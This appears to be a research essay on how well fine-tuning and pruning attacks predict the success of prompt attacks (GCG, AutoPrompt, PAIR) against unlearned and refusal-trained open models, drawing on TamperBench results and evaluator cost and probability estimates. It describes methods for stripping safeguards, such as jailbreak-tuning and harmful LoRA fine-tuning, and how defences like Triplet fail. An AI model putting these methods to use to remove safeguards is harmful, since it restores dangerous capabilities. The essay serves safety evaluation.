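In a second version of the experiment, the team also left out one prompt attack at a time from the predictors. With four predictors, adding tampering attacks to the available choices raised the result from 0.77 to 0.83. The main text gives these numbers as r, but the corresponding graph shows R². The improvement is similar either way, with the typical error falling by about 14% if the numbers are R² and about 13% if they are r.

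Part of that improvement comes from having more sets to choose from, because each number is the best result among all the available sets. With one prompt attack left out, there are five ways to choose four of the other five prompt attacks, but 330 ways to choose four attacks once the six tampering attacks are included. The 330 sets include those five, so their best result can't be worse. Even useless extra predictors would probably raise the best result a little. A fairer comparison would choose the set using some unlearning methods and score it on others. LLM GAT publishes the evaluation results for 64 of the models, so other researchers could do much of this without running any attacks.

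The outcome also overlapped with the predictors. Leaving out GCG, for example, removes it from the predictors, but the worst result still covers all six prompts. If AutoPrompt was one of the predictors and did best on a model, its result was also the outcome being predicted. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a rule can carry over to new unlearning methods than that it can carry over to new attacks.

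Che and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the value of tampering attacks. The two strongest prompts, GCG and AutoPrompt, had such similar results that either could substitute for the other. A real attacker's prompt might resemble neither, in which case known prompts would be worse predictors of its success. Tampering attacks could also be worse predictors, as happened with the Institute's attack.

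Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the gain from each prompt attack, as measured by average R². An evaluator who wants to know how well a typical automated prompt will do should run another automated prompt. Tampering attacks are more likely to help with predicting the worst case, which may come from an attack unlike those already tried.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

*TamperBench* covers a wider range of models than the unlearning study, but it tests whether attacks remove refusals, not whether they recover unlearned knowledge. It tests attacks on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

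Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two of these use plain examples, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, and one uses examples in French. The other three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains on harmful examples written as jailbreaks. Two of the remaining attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text, and the third disturbs the embedding layer.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the developers ran 40 trials with different settings. They kept the trial that produced the most harmful responses without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. They used StrongREJECT to score each response from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the response was.

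Jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its mean score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning and 0.81 for plain LoRA. However, it had more chances to come first, because it supplied three of the six attacks that train on harmful examples. If all six were equally strong, one of those three would still come first on ten or eleven models.

An evaluator who ran only jailbreak-tuning would have found the worst case on 14 of 21 models. Running only plain LoRA would have underestimated the worst case by at least 0.03 on average, since the worst case can't be below the jailbreak-tuning score. The gap was 0.08 on Qwen3-8B (0.81 against a worst case of 0.89) and 0.05 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.83 against 0.88).

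Gaps of this size would not change a decision about whether either model's weights are safe to release, but they could change which model ranks as more vulnerable. Llama is slightly more vulnerable than Qwen under LoRA alone and slightly less vulnerable in the worst case, but the differences of 0.02 and 0.01 are too small to support either ranking.

An earlier version of the paper shows that a single attack can be much more misleading on a defended model. The table's middle columns give the average score across the malicious attacks and the highest score across all nine attacks. The last column is therefore how much an evaluator would miss on average by picking one malicious attack at random.

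| Model | Average malicious attack | Worst case | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Triplet is a defence that trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. It cut the average score by 0.25 but the worst-case score by only 0.01. If tested with only one attack, it would usually have looked like a substantial improvement, but at least one attack worked about as well as it did on the undefended model.

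Fine-tuning on harmless text would have been the least effective way to find the worst case. In the same version, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34 under the two harmless fine-tuning attacks, 0.53 below its worst case. But unrelated fine-tuning is also one of the two tampering attacks whose success tracked that of the Institute's prompts on unlearned models. The models and goals differ, but the same trade-off probably applies in both cases. A strong attack finds the worst case but makes nearly every model look similarly vulnerable, while a gentle one leaves enough variation between models to predict which are vulnerable to prompts.

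### Settings and lost ability

The two versions of *TamperBench* also show how much the settings matter. The earlier version used 64 harmful examples for plain LoRA fine-tuning and 5,000 examples, only 2% of them harmful, for jailbreak-tuning. The later version used 1,350 examples for every fine-tuning attack, and in the malicious attacks all of them were harmful.

This change erased Triplet's apparent advantage in refusals. In the earlier version, the model with Triplet refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 15% for the undefended model. In the later version, its refusal rate was about the same as the undefended model's 10%, while the model with TAR still refused 38%. An evaluator who ran the right kinds of attack with weak settings would have ranked Triplet as highly as TAR.

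A separate experiment varied only the LoRA attack. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Changing the training algorithm made no difference. The gain from more data is more than twice the gap between the mean scores of jailbreak-tuning and plain LoRA. An evaluator with limited time may learn more by tuning one fine-tuning attack properly than by adding a second.

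The limit on lost ability also changes the results. Without a limit, the search can find settings that destroy the model while raising its StrongREJECT score. Full fine-tuning lowered one defended Llama model's MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to 0%. Such a model may comply with every request, but it is unlikely to give an attacker much practical help. A limit that is too strict excludes attacks that leave a model somewhat less capable but still dangerous. When the developers relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose sharply for three Qwen models and the version of Llama with Triplet.

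Chance also affects which trials pass. The earlier version measured MMLU-Pro on only 140 questions, so a score of 44% has a standard error of about four points, and a trial near the limit could land on either side. Choosing the most harmful of 40 trials favours those that passed by luck. An evaluator can reduce this problem by retesting the chosen model on more questions.

Attack settings matter for unlearned models too. Che and colleagues ran nine fine-tuning attacks on the best TAR checkpoint and report that only one raised its WMDP-Bio score by more than ten points. (Their summary of results, however, lists the largest gain from tampering as eight points.) An evaluator who ran one of the nine at random would most likely have seen almost no effect.

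### What each attack costs

Fine-tuning is an attractive substitute for a suite partly because it needs little computing. The table shows how many passes each attack needed in the unlearning study. A backward pass computes how to change the weights or the input.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
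| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Latent attack | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Each fine-tuning attack | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The table exaggerates fine-tuning's advantage because it leaves out the longest fine-tuning runs and counts each training step as one pass, even though a step processes between 8 and 64 passages. The eight relearning runs together processed about 1,800 passages. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so this is equivalent to about 5,300 forward passes on single passages. If each GCG pass handles one text, all eight relearning runs together take about as much compute as the shortest GCG search.

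A single run with known settings still takes far less compute. The one-step attack, which worked well on six of the eight best checkpoints, used about as much compute as 190 forward passes. An evaluator could reasonably start with that attack and stop if it succeeds.

Ruling out a successful attack takes much more computation. The search in *TamperBench* chose among six training lengths, from 16 to 1,024 steps per trial. If it tried each length equally often, 40 trials would take about 13,000 steps for one attack on one model. *TamperBench* did not search for better settings for the embedding attack, because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. The score for the embedding attack may therefore understate what it can do.

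Measuring only computation also leaves out people's time. The hand-written prompt needed no passes, but someone had to revise it until it worked. An evaluator can automate fine-tuning and run it on every checkpoint during development, which is harder to do with hand-written prompts.

### When fine-tuning succeeds

LLM GAT lists results for models that had hazardous biology unlearned with the RR method. The best RR checkpoint scores 26% on WMDP-Bio, close to guessing, but tampering raises its score to 66%, not far below the original model's 70%.

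If the developer plans to publish the weights, the evaluator can stop after one successful attack, because it refutes the claim that unlearning protects the model from people who can change it. Further attacks might raise the measured success by a few points, but they would not change the decision. The same applies to a hosted model whose customers can fine-tune it, unless the provider can reliably block that kind of training. A company that keeps its weights private should also consider what would happen if someone stole them.

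If a hosted model accepts only text, the evaluator still has to find out whether prompts work, even after tampering succeeds. Successful tampering shows that most of the knowledge is probably still in the weights, but this is true of nearly every unlearned model. Among the eight best checkpoints, prompts gained at least seven points on three (ELM, RMU and RMU + LAT), so an evaluator who knew nothing else about a model might estimate a 38% chance of such a gain. Tampering gained more than 30 points on seven of the eight, including all three of those, so seeing it succeed should raise the estimate only to three in seven, or 43%.

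The same calculation can be written as a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(tampering succeeds | prompts work) / P(tampering succeeds | prompts fail) = (3/3) / (4/5) = 1.25

A ratio of 1 would mean the result carried no information. Eight models give only a rough estimate of the ratio, but an attack that succeeds on almost every model can't have a ratio much above 1, however many models an evaluator tests.

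Fine-tuning can still limit the evaluator's uncertainty about prompt attacks. The best prompt attack raised the RR model to 28%, so the strongest possible prompt would reach at least that. If the upper estimate from fine-tuning holds, it would reach at most 66%. That range is too wide to justify a claim of safety. Better prompts can narrow it by raising the lower limit, but more fine-tuning can only raise the upper limit.

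The evaluator should therefore next run pruning and unrelated fine-tuning, the two tampering attacks whose success correlated with that of the Institute's prompts, along with several different kinds of prompt attack. If pruning restores a lot of the score, the evaluator has reason to spend more time on prompts. If it restores little, that is some reassurance, but the known correlations are too weak for pruning to replace the prompts.

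A malicious fine-tuning attack is almost certain to succeed against a refusal-trained model whose weights will be public, since all 21 models in *TamperBench* were vulnerable to at least one attack. To rank hosted models, an evaluator might do better with plain harmful requests, which ranked models much as a large prompt suite did in the fast-proxies study by Beyer and colleagues.

### When fine-tuning fails

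Suppose relearning raises another unlearned model's score by only three points. The knowledge may be gone, but the model may also be too damaged to answer, the settings may be wrong, or the defence may block fine-tuning in particular.

Damage is the easiest of these to check. A model that resists tampering may also have trouble writing, as the TAR checkpoint did. General weakness can also look like resistance in refusal tests. In *TamperBench*, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 after malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. Their refusal rates were almost the same (12% and 10%), and the gap came mostly from the smaller model giving worse answers.

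If the model works normally, the evaluator should search for better settings before drawing any conclusion. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one unlearning method in ten really removes the knowledge and the other nine only hide it. Fine-tuning fails on 95% of models that have lost the knowledge and, because of poor settings, on 10% of models that are only hiding it. After one failure, the chance that the knowledge is gone is

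(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10) = 51%

If a thorough search cuts the 10% to 2%, the same failure raises the chance to 84%.

Adding a different attack can also help, depending on how much its failures overlap with the first attack's. Suppose a second attack also fails on 95% of the models that have lost the knowledge, but misses 30% of those that are hiding it. If its misses are independent of the first attack's, a second failure raises the chance that the knowledge is gone from 51% to 77%. If it misses every model the first one missed, the chance barely changes. A weak correlation between two attacks therefore makes them more useful together in a suite, even though it makes one a worse predictor of the other.

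The second attack should preferably not be a variant of fine-tuning. Some safeguards slow fine-tuning but fail when an attacker removes a direction from the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test because users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

For a hosted model, a failed fine-tuning attack seems more reassuring, because prompts rarely recover more than fine-tuning does. However, exceptions are more likely where fine-tuning gains little, because prompts then have a smaller gain to exceed. If fine-tuning had gained only a few points on ten of the 65 models, and those ten included all five on which the Institute's attack recovered more, the upper estimate would have failed on half of the models where a developer would want to rely on it. The evaluator still has to run the prompt suite on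 such a model, including conversations and prompts tailored to individual questions, before a developer can treat the small gain as evidence of safety.
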